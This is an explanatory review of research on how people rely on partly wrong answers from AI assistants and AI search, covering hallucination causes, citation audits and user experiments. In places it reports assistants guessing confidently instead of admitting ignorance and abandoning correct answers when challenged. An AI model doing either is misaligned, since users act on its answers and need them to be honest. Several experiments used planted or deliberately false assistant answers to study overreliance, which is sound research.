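# How users rely on partly incorrect outputs from generative AI assistants

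## What counts as a partly wrong answer, and what is reliance on one?

Generative AI assistants answer questions with text written by a large language model (LLM), a computer program fitted to very large amounts of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind, and search engines now show similar answers above their lists of links. Ordinary search results are retrieved documents, which are existing pages or passages that someone other than the system wrote. Assistants' answers are often partly wrong, meaning they mix correct claims with incorrect ones or leave out something the user needed. Researchers study what people do with partly wrong answers, which depends on the person's task as well as the number of mistakes.

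### How right and wrong claims end up in one answer

An LLM builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token based on the question and the answer so far, and the software picks one of the likelier ones. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers fit the model to a large body of text, and post-training, in which they adjust it to give more useful and truthful answers. Without a search tool, the assistant does not look anything up. A hallucination is plausible content that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on.

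Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that even a model fitted to error-free text would produce some falsehoods. They compare writing with an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid and invalid ones. A model's rate of false statements is, roughly, at least twice its error rate at sorting. A model can learn to sort good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts.

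Post-training removes some of these errors, but the usual tests work against this by rewarding guesses. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong.

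With web retrieval, the product runs a search and copies passages from the retrieved documents into the model's input. The model then writes from the question, the passages and what it learned in training. Retrieval reduces hallucinations, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, but when a search finds nothing useful, the incentive to guess is the same as without retrieval.

An answer is therefore likely to mix correct and incorrect claims. The rule on who needs a visa for a country may appear on thousands of pages, while one consulate's current processing time may appear on a single page that changes every few months. A model will probably get the rule right more often than the processing time, but it writes both in the same tone. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, gives an example in which a small and a larger Qwen model produced confidently worded explanations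 of the same length and form. They differed on one anatomical fact, which decided the answer. Style gives readers little help in judging accuracy in such cases, yet they often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of it, according to *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a synthesis of about 50 papers for Microsoft.

### A visa question with one error

Suppose a traveller who flies in four weeks is about to post a visa application and asks an assistant, "Will my visa arrive before my flight?" The consulate takes six weeks to process a standard application and one week to process an express one, and its enquiry desk closes at 1 pm. Here are two versions of the assistant's answer, each with six claims, one of which is wrong.

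| Claim | Office-hours version | Processing-time version |
|---|---|---|
| The trip requires a visa | Correct | Correct |
| The consulate keeps the passport until it decides | Correct | Correct |
| Standard processing time | Correct (six weeks) | **Wrong (three weeks)** |
| Express processing takes one week, for a fee | Correct | Correct |
| A courier returns the passport | Correct | Correct |
| Closing time of the enquiry desk | **Wrong (5 pm)** | Correct (1 pm) |

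Both versions get five claims out of six right, so both are 83% correct. If the office hours are wrong, a traveller still learns that the standard service is too slow, pays for express and has her passport back in time. At worst, she finds the desk closed one afternoon. If the processing time is wrong, she sees "three weeks", chooses the standard service to save the fee, and has no passport on the day of the flight. That answer is 83% correct but still misleads her, because the percentage measures how much of the text is right, not how the error affects her decision.

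The processing time is the decisive claim in this example, because the traveller's decision depends on it. An error in any other claim is incidental. Whether a claim is decisive depends on what the user plans to do. For someone handing in the application in person at 3 pm on the last possible day, the closing time would be decisive too. Four more correct claims about photographs and fees would raise the score of the version with the wrong processing time to 90% correct, but the traveller would still miss her flight.

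In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) found the same problem at scale. They had GPT-4o write paragraph-long answers to 6,733 questions, then had an LLM falsify or delete the most important fact in each while changing little else. Their baseline was FActScore, an established method that splits an answer into short claims and reports the share supported by a trusted source. For questions with a single right answer, falsifying the key fact lowered the average score only from 82.6% to 76.6%. Deleting it left the score at 82.8%. When they counted only claims that GPT-4o had labelled vital to the question, the falsified answers scored 48.7%, compared with 72.8% for the originals.

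That is a much clearer signal, though a model, not a user, chose the vital claims. The labels also seem less meaningful for open-ended requests such as a short biography, where GPT-4o marked about eleven claims per answer as vital. Tests like these are output audits, which score an assistant's answers without observing any user.

### False claims, missing conditions, bad reasons and bad citations

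*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot answer whose decisive claim was false. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The answer was right that reduced fares existed but wrong that passengers who had already travelled could claim one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt relied on the answer when he bought two full-price tickets, and he later won $650.88 in damages. The airline did not disclose what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have used an LLM.

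An answer can also mislead without containing a false sentence. In August 2025 a Spanish couple could not board their flight to Puerto Rico. One of them, Mery Caldass, said in a video that she had asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa and that the answer was no. As The Olive Press' *Don't trust ChatGPT* (2025) pointed out, that was true, but Spanish citizens need an electronic travel authorisation, the ESTA, instead. ChatGPT's answer left the ESTA out, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport*. By contrast, when Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, missed a conference in Chile, the assistant's claim that he needed no visa was false, according to OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025).

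A fact-checker going through an answer sentence by sentence would catch Pollard's error but could miss Caldass's. To catch a missing condition, the checker needs a list of what the answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) compares answers with such a list of reference facts and gives some facts more weight than others. In the visa example, the answer might correctly give one week for express processing but omit that the consulate offers it only to people who have held a visa before. A first-time applicant would then pay the fee and still wait six weeks.

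Sometimes the conclusion is right but the reasoning is wrong. An assistant might correctly conclude that the visa will arrive too late, but give a holiday closure as the reason. The traveller makes the right decision this time, but next year, with no holiday in the way, she again applies four weeks ahead, which is still too late. Such answers have been common in mathematics, at least from earlier models. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human checkers found sound reasoning behind only about half of 117 correct answers to olympiad-style problems. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning, as scored automatically, behind 50–69% of correct answers from three small open models. Neither result is much of a guide to the strongest current assistants, but both show that a correct final answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

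A claim can be true even if the page cited for it does not support it. An answer with such a citation is not partly wrong in the sense used so far, but it misleads anyone who takes the link as evidence. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested research agents built on 14 models. These agents run many searches and write a report with citations. For the frontier models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited pages supported only 39–77% of the claims attached to them.

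Those figures measure whether the page supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not contain it, or left the matter uncertain. The researchers also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may have lowered a model's score when the link was meant for only the last sentence. Still, Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, also found many statements that the answers' listed sources did not support.

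### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the user's belief about how dependable the assistant is. Reliance is behaviour that occurs when the assistant's output changes what the user decides or produces. The traveller who doesn't pay the express fee because of the answer has relied on it, regardless of how much trust in chatbots she would report in a survey.

Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated trust had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, and it accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. People can also rely on a system they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they distrusted AI because of its hallucinations and shallow reasoning, but they still relied on it heavily, partly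 because asking a machine is socially easier than asking an expert. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) identifies saving time and reducing workload as other reasons for reliance that have little to do with trust.

Overreliance means acting on output that is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right and would have helped. Appropriate reliance means using the output where it is right and setting it aside where it is wrong. Passi and colleagues arrange these in a two-by-two table of correct or incorrect output against acceptance or rejection. They caution that most studies assume an output is either fully right or fully wrong.

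A partly wrong answer belongs in several cells of that table at once. A traveller who believes both the three-week processing time and the courier delivery overrelies on one claim and relies correctly on the other. If she notices a wrong closing time and rejects the whole answer, she underrelies on the part about the express option. Ibrahim and colleagues call this the problem of the unit of reliance, since people may accept one element of an answer while rejecting another.

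Overreliance, defined this way, can be reasonable. Passi and colleagues take an example from Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. The tribunal likewise found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, although the information was false.

### Skepticism, verification and reliance

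A user has some chances to catch a wrong claim between reading it and acting on it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of studies on hallucinations and the users who encounter them, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish three constructs that the research often conflates.

Skepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking. It can start from the output, when a claim looks implausible, contradicts another part of the answer or conflicts with what the user already knows. It can also start from the category of content, when the user knows that assistants often get, for example, numbers or policy details wrong. Three weeks is a plausible time for a visa, so the traveller's only real reason to doubt it is that it is the kind of detail assistants often get wrong. None of the reviewed studies varied the category of content, so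 none shows that this kind of skepticism works as described.

Verification is checking a claim against another source, and Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification. Reliance comes last in their sequence, but a user can skip steps, for example by relying on an answer without doubting it or rejecting it without identifying a specific error.

Users who doubt an answer often don't check it, because they came to get something done and may feel they don't have time. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 77 participants used a GPT-4 chatbot for a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers to see whether participants would act on them. Some of the participants who overrelied most hesitated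 and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but then accepted the misinformation.

Asking the same assistant a follow-up question does not verify its answer, because the reply comes from the source in doubt. The reply may not even be informative, since Passi and colleagues note that LLMs sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. The experiment probably encouraged acceptance somewhat, because participants had a time limit and were instructed to complete the tasks with the LLM.

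A check can also fail to find the error. The traveller might look up the desk's closing time, find it correct, and feel reassured about the rest. She might open the page cited for the processing time, see that it is the right consulate's visa page, and stop there without noticing that it gives only the fees. Or she might find an old page that also gives three weeks. In each case she has tried to check the answer and still believes the wrong claim. Even a user who finds a contradiction may not know which source is right. The Air Canada reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known which part of the website was accurate.

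Most experiments record only reliance, the last step in this sequence. All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When a warning label makes people follow fewer wrong answers, data on reliance alone doesn't show whether they found the errors or just used the assistant less.

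## How does a generated answer differ from search results in what people see and trust?

When the traveller reads that a visa takes three weeks, she can judge the claim only by what is on the screen until she checks it. Search results and a generated answer show her different things, even when both draw on the same web pages.

### What each display lets a reader infer

Suppose she types her question into a search engine that shows only links. The consulate's page comes first, then a visa agency's, then a travel forum. Each entry has a domain name, a title and a line or two of text, often with a date. From the domain she can tell who published the figure and whether they would know. The consulate decides how long applications take, the agency earns money from express applications, and someone on the forum knows how long one application took last year.

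The order of the results is a weaker cue. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google has refined its ranking over three decades and applies particularly strict criteria to health pages. A high position is therefore some evidence of quality, but a page can rank first and still be out of date.

Search results also show whether publishers agree. If the consulate gives six weeks and the agency gives three, she may see the conflict without opening either page and have a reason to look further. Agreement is reassuring, but it adds no evidence if the sites all copied the same old figure.

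An assistant might retrieve the same three pages and write, "Standard processing takes three weeks, so your visa should arrive in time." This text includes the agency's figure but omits the consulate's, and nothing on the screen shows that the sources disagreed. The publishers' names are in small links, so she has to look at the links to see who published the information, which a results page would have shown her at once.

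The answer also compares the processing time with the date of her flight, which she would otherwise have to do herself. This makes the answer more useful if the processing time is right. But the comparison isn't evidence that it is right, because a model can compare a wrong figure with her flight date just as fluently.

The philosopher P.D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveyed the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argued that chatbots present a new kind of challenge. People's reasons for trusting different sources fit that view. In a 2024 Penn State interview, the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar described participants who trusted Wikipedia because anyone can edit it, so somebody will correct a mistake. They trusted ChatGPT because they could have a human-like conversation with it, which, unlike open editing, has no bearing on whether the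 information is accurate.

### How often a generated answer comes first

Many people never choose between a generated answer and ordinary search results, because Google places AI Overviews, summaries written by its Gemini model, above its links for some searches and not for others. To measure how often this happens, Li and Aral ran 11,372 real search queries through Google in each of seven countries in October and November 2024, collecting 79,604 pages of results (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025).

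Whether an overview appeared depended most on the form of the query. Overviews appeared for 49% of questions, 16% of statements and 4% of searches for a particular website. The share also varied by topic, from 56% for general knowledge and 51% for health to 5% for shopping and 1% for queries that mentioned Covid. It varied less between countries, from 42% in the United States to 33% in Brazil. Two thirds of the queries were questions, many of them from research datasets, so these figures don't measure how often everyday searches produce an overview.

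More recent figures show the same pattern. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending US queries in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. In September 2026 Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions, most of them several lines long, and got overviews for 96.4%. Someone who types "visa processing time" may well get a list of links, but she will probably get an answer if she explains her travel dates and asks whether the visa will arrive in time.

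### Which sources the links lead to

An overview can leave out top-ranked pages and cite sites that are not on the first page of results, so readers who assume it summarizes the best-ranked pages will often be wrong. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. In the health searches, the overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages that ranked in the top five.

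The two teams disagree about whether the sources cited in overviews are better or worse than search results. Xu and colleagues scored domains on a 0-to-1 credibility index built from ratings of news sites. Domains cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for first-page results. Agnoli and colleagues scored individual pages on six criteria, such as whether a page names a qualified author, lists its references and gives its date. The overviews' sources scored lower than the top five results on four of the six. The overviews also cited more commercial health publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, and fewer academic and government sites.

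The measures probably explain more of the disagreement than the subject matter does. The few health searches in the trending sample also favoured the overviews' sources, so subject matter alone does not explain it. A domain's reputation for news is a poor predictor of whether one of its health pages names an author, and the index covered only 60% of the overviews' links and 49% of the first-page results. The comparison groups also differed, and a whole first page includes weaker results than the top five. For health questions, the page-level scores seem to be the better guide.

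Some answers have no links. The audit *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 answers on politics, health and the environment from four generative search engines. About 9% had no citations in the text, and the rest had nine on average. Agnoli and colleagues found that a similar share of overviews had no sources. The share rose from 6.4% for questions they classed as low-risk to 17.6% for high-risk ones, which included possible emergencies.

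### How often the cited pages support the answer

A link beside a sentence suggests that the linked page contains the claim, but in early generative search engines the page often did not. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford sent 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat and had crowdworkers judge the answers. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) reports that about 50% of statements were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and about 75% of citations supported the statement they accompanied (citation precision).

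The best-written answers tended to have the weakest support. These systems did well when they could copy from a web page and badly when they had to combine several. Answers made of copied sentences read awkwardly but matched their sources, while smoother answers were more likely to contain the model's own additions. Readers who took fluency as a sign of accuracy, as people often do, would therefore tend to trust the answers with weaker support.

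Measurements from 2026 vary widely. Xu and colleagues had an LLM split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in the pages, 2.7% contradicted them, and 1.4% concerned points on which the pages conflicted with each other. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. The researchers could not check social media or YouTube links, so some of the claims counted as missing from the pages may have had support there.

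Agnoli and colleagues got a much worse result for health. They estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements that could be checked. Their automatic checker was too strict, so they corrected its result using 100 statements they had judged by hand. Because that sample is small, the true share could be some way from 56.7%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

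Differences in the queries probably explain part of the gap between the two results. About half of the trending queries concerned sports, where an answer may need only a score or a date, while the health questions averaged 44 words and often described a personal situation. The tests also differed. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it. Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against the pages cited for it, which is closer to what a reader does when clicking the link beside a sentence. The research agents in *Cited but Not Verified* also did badly on a test of individual links.

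Some of the rise from 50% in 2023 to 89% in 2026 is probably progress, but the products, questions and counting rules all changed, and the health figure is not far above the 2023 figure.

Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources was largely independent of how well they supported the claims.

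### What labels, links and highlighting do to trust

Li and Aral also tested how people respond to these cues, in a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Each participant read answers to nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The text came from an early version of AI Overviews, collected in January 2024. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The trust score was the average of these ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

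The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups. One group saw plain text and was told that AI had written it. Another saw the same text in the box that Google uses for a quoted passage, and was told that AI had not written it. The other groups saw AI answers with links, coloured highlighting, other users' feedback, or an explanation of how AI search works. The explanation had no effect on average. The main results for the other features are below, in points on the 7-point scale.

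| Comparison | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| "Not AI" label instead of "AI" label | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| AI answer with links instead of none | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| One bad link instead of all valid links | −0.021 (not significant) | −0.008 (not significant) |
| Highlighting instead of none | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Only low-confidence highlighting instead of both colours | −0.338 | −0.490 |
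| Negative instead of positive user feedback | −0.213 | −0.286 |

The evidence that people trust AI search less than traditional search is weaker than it sounds. The difference was 0.043 points, and the standard test treated every rating as independent even though each participant gave nine. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, 27% of the shuffles produced a difference at least that large. The evidence for an effect on sharing was stronger.

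The "traditional search" group also saw a single passage instead of a list of results, with no competing publishers and no disagreement. The experiment therefore isolates what people think of AI as an author, but doesn't measure how much the cues on a real results page affect trust. A small experiment by three students at Aalborg University came a little closer, since participants could compare a chatbot's answer with Google's top result. Many used Google to check the chatbot and often trusted Google more, even when both gave the same answer.

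Links raised trust by 0.091 points, a small shift on a scale where ratings commonly differed by more than a point. Whether one of the links was bad made no detectable difference to trust. The researchers replaced one reference in an answer with a broken link in five of the seven answers used for this test, and with a link to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant saw bad links in three answers, picked at random.

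People could hardly notice a bad link without opening it, and few seem to have done so. Participants who saw links made only about a third of a click more per page than those who didn't. The result therefore shows that links reassure people who don't open them, but it doesn't show much about what people do after they land on a broken page. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites two earlier studies with a similar result, in which more citations made answers seem more credible whether or not the citations supported the text.

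Links affected frequent users of generative AI about as much as everyone else. The increase was larger among people without a college degree and among those who worked outside technology.

Two of the original answers contained errors before the researchers changed anything. The answer on how governments fight inflation included raising spending and cutting taxes, which are measures against deflation, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral left this answer out of the comparison of good and bad links. In the main comparison, however, links significantly raised trust in it, even though the cited article's title showed the error.

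Lower average trust in AI helps only if people's trust falls more for wrong claims than for right ones. Here, links raised trust about twice as much as the AI label lowered it, and the increase was not noticeably smaller when the link was bad. Someone who responds this way will trust a correct answer without links too little and a wrong answer with links too much. Making people more suspicious of AI in general would lower their trust in both answers without helping them tell the two apart.

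In the highlighted answers, green marked statements with a valid reference, and orange marked claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. Trust fell most when participants saw only orange highlighting. Losing trust after a warning is sensible, but participants rated each answer as a whole, so the scores don't show whether they doubted only the orange claims or the entire text. If they doubted the entire text, they also lost trust in claims that were correct.

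Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low. The design doesn't quite support this, because no group saw only green highlighting. The average effect of highlighting includes answers highlighted only in orange, which may account for most of the drop in trust.

The user feedback was random and had no connection with the quality of the answer. Some participants read that 65% to 95% of users had found the information helpful, and others read that only 5% to 35% had. These numbers affected trust about ten times as much as a bad link did. They also appeared in the answer itself, so participants could see them without clicking.

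### Conversational style and false health claims

A chatbot's conversational style gives users a cue that a list of links doesn't. *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) tested the effect of this style in a preregistered experiment with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one prompt from a set and received an answer in either a more or a less conversational style. Every answer contained misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

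Participants found the more conversational version more credible. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people usually hold a "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions, and that a conversational style makes this rule less likely to come to mind. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Sundar adds that such answers seem tailored because they are so specific to the user's question. An answer's conversational style and specificity are not evidence of whether ginger treats cancer.

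The researchers also varied the means of checking. One group had none, another saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a third had to click a verification button before going on, and a fourth could choose whether to click it. The warning icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked it.

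That share is probably higher than in ordinary use, since the participants thought they were testing a product and the button was in plain view. People who already doubted the answer may also have been more likely to click, so the check may not explain all of their lower trust. The compulsory button is a better test of checking itself, because everyone in that group had to use it. But the health claims were blatantly false, and a check might have less effect on someone reading a mostly correct answer with one plausible error.

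### Ratings are not decisions

Almost all of these results are ratings of trust, which is only loosely related to reliance. Even Li and Aral's sharing measure records what people said they would do, and no participant had to act on an answer about tax or vaccines.

Li and Aral recorded time and clicks, and they report that trust predicts behaviour. Participants spent less time on answers they trusted more, but the difference was about one second per point of trust, on pages that took most of a minute. Trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in time, and no more than that of the variation in clicks. The click counts are also a poor measure of interest in the sources because they included clicks on the rating questions.

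*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides stronger evidence that style affects what people accept. Even with fact-checking tools, people agreed more with a chatbot's incorrect answers when the chatbot was warmer. Whether people checked depended mainly on the person, with some always checking and others never doing so. Those who never check have only the answer's wording and the look of its links as evidence.

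## Do people decide better with a generated answer or with documents?

Researchers give one group a generated answer and another group documents, set both groups the same task and score their decisions. On average, the groups often score about the same, and the group with generated answers is usually faster. But the average scores depend heavily on how often the model is wrong, because people with a generated answer tend to do much worse than people with documents on the questions the model gets wrong.

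### One wrong measurement in a choice between two cars

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, recruited 90 people in the United States for an experiment in spring 2023. Participants imagined running a delivery service in a city and made five choices, each between two SUVs. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length, because it would hold many parcels and still be easy to park. Cargo space meant everything behind the driver's seat with the other seats folded down. Each choice had a right answer, which anyone could work out from the length and cargo space of each SUV.

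Some participants, picked at random, used a search engine built on Bing, which returned links with short descriptions. The others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which generated an answer to each question without access to earlier ones. Everyone had to search at least once before each choice and could search up to ten times.

The first four choices were between popular car models that GPT-3.5 usually described correctly. The fifth was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. Cargo space decided this choice, and GPT-3.5 tended to get that part of its answer wrong. It gave the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, which made the SUV with more space look like the one with less. The researchers didn't plant this error, but they chose the question because GPT-3.5 was prone to it.

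People using the search engine averaged 3.4 minutes per choice, compared with 1.6 minutes for people using GPT-3.5. On the first four choices, the search group was right 92% of the time and the GPT-3.5 group 95%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the 4Runner question, the search group was right 93% of the time, but the GPT-3.5 group fell to 47%.

Nobody in the group corrected the mistake. The 47% who chose the right car had received correct information. Whether people received correct information depended on how they asked, because the researchers had set the tool to give the same answer whenever it got the same query.

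Of the 51 people using GPT-3.5, 30 asked only one question about the 4Runner. Twenty-three of them got a wrong comparison and chose the wrong car, and most of these had pasted in the whole question from the task. The other seven, who had mostly put the question in their own words, got a correct answer. Of the ten people who asked two questions, six got correct answers and chose the right car. The remaining eleven asked at least four questions, enough to look up each measurement separately, and all of them got correct figures and chose the right car.

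All 51 people chose in line with what the tool told them. None of the 27 who got a wrong answer went back to ask about a particular car or measurement. The earlier rounds may have encouraged this, because pasting in a whole comparison had saved time and usually worked. Over the five rounds, people using GPT-3.5 put more into each query, while people using the search engine put in less. Many in the search group opened product or comparison pages that listed the measurements for both cars.

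Participants rated the tools just after the 4Runner question. Both groups gave similarly high marks for reliability, and the GPT-3.5 group was much happier with the experience (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1). A company relying on these ratings would not have learned that half of these users had just chosen wrongly. In a second experiment, highlighting the model's low-confidence measurements led more people to choose correctly.

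GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current assistant that searches the web would probably get the 4Runner right. But people followed the answer whether it was right or wrong, and that result may still matter.

### Checking an answer against an article, passages or an explanation

Newer experiments show a similar pattern when people judge an answer instead of choosing a product. In a March 2026 study, Irons, Cooper and colleagues at Australia's national science agency asked 162 members of the public to mark fifteen answers as correct or incorrect. An AI had extracted the answers from three news articles about threatened animals, and they covered points such as where a study took place and what it found.

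The model, GPT-OSS 20B, got all fifteen right, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong answers, which they edited to match the correct ones in format and detail. About 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

Each participant had one of three aids. One group could open the full article as a PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. The last group read an explanation generated by the same model, which was given the article and instructed to justify the answer. For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why the answer was incorrect, and the researchers kept those explanations. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check each answer.

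| | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy of all judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The last two rows follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the groups, is misleading because the groups made different kinds of mistakes. People who read explanations accepted nearly every right answer but also most of the wrong ones. People who read passages caught twice as many wrong answers but rejected about one right answer in six, perhaps because the three paragraphs didn't always contain the evidence.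 At this error rate, the first group's overreliance and the second group's underreliance reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount.

All three groups were about equally confident. The explanations also raised trust in the AI that wrote the original answers, although every group judged answers from the same set.

The aid made little difference to accuracy on short answers such as a location. It mattered more for lists and summaries, where people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. Those answers could be partly wrong and hard to catch. For example, one article described a Scottish project that fed predators to keep them from raiding the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse. The wrong version of its main finding was right that the feeding had helped the birds but gave false figures for how much.

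These explanations were probably worse than those a good assistant would write, because the model was instructed to defend answers that were sometimes false. An explanation that presented the evidence without recommending a verdict might have done less harm.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found the same result. In that study, 80 crowdworkers judged whether claims were true. People trying to fool readers had written the claims from Wikipedia, and half were false. One group saw only the claim. Three other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, or both. A fifth group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

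GPT-3.5 reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often participants were right, depending on whether the model was.

| What participants saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages. They needed about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had seen no evidence.

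Reading the passages didn't help much with those claims either, since 54% accuracy is close to chance. The claims that misled GPT-3.5 were probably hard for people too, partly because the ten passages sometimes lacked the necessary evidence. The model was right about 80% of the time when the passages contained all the evidence and 68% when they didn't. But in the car experiment, the fifth question was hard only for the model, and people with search results had no trouble with it. Documents therefore protect people more or less well depending on whether they contain the answer the model missed.

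People given both the passages and the explanation took as long as those given only the passages, and they were still right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong. That was not significantly better than with the explanation alone, although each group had only 16 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), 22 people could use web search and a chatbot side by side, and whether they checked an answer had almost no relation to whether they ended up with the right one.

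Some participants in the 2023 experiment resisted a wrong explanation. Those who had no passages to consult most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false and then gave details that supported it. Newer models may make this kind of error less often, which would leave readers with fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

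### Wrong answers about videos

Checking a claim against a video takes longer than checking it against a paragraph, so people have more reason to rely on an assistant's account of a video. Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) tested this with 917 people in the United States and Britain in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. In each of three rounds, participants answered three questions using three YouTube videos about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games or the Titan submersible. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant that had access to the videos and was built on Gemini 3 Flash, a much newer model than GPT-3.5.

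For some of the AI group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds, then gave plausible but false answers in the third because the researchers had instructed it to. Each question asked for a single fact, such as the name of a gallery, so these answers were wholly rather than partly wrong.

The helpful assistant raised accuracy from 86% to 93% among people who watched the relevant part of a longer video. Among people who didn't watch it, accuracy was 27 to 35 percentage points higher with the assistant than without. We can't use this larger gain to compare an answer with a document, because people who had neither watched the video nor asked an assistant had little information. The assistant also saved time, especially with longer videos.

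When the assistant gave false answers, accuracy among people who had not watched the relevant part fell to about 20%, around 30 points lower than among people who had not watched it and had no assistant. Accuracy fell by only five to nine points among those who had watched it. Watching probably protected them, but people chose whether to watch, and those who did may already have been more careful.

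In the false-answer round, 45% of answers about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones came from people who hadn't seen the relevant part of the video. A minority became more careful. For short videos, 15.7% of people asked the deceptive assistant and then watched the relevant part, compared with 7.9% with the helpful assistant. Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, deceptive or absent.

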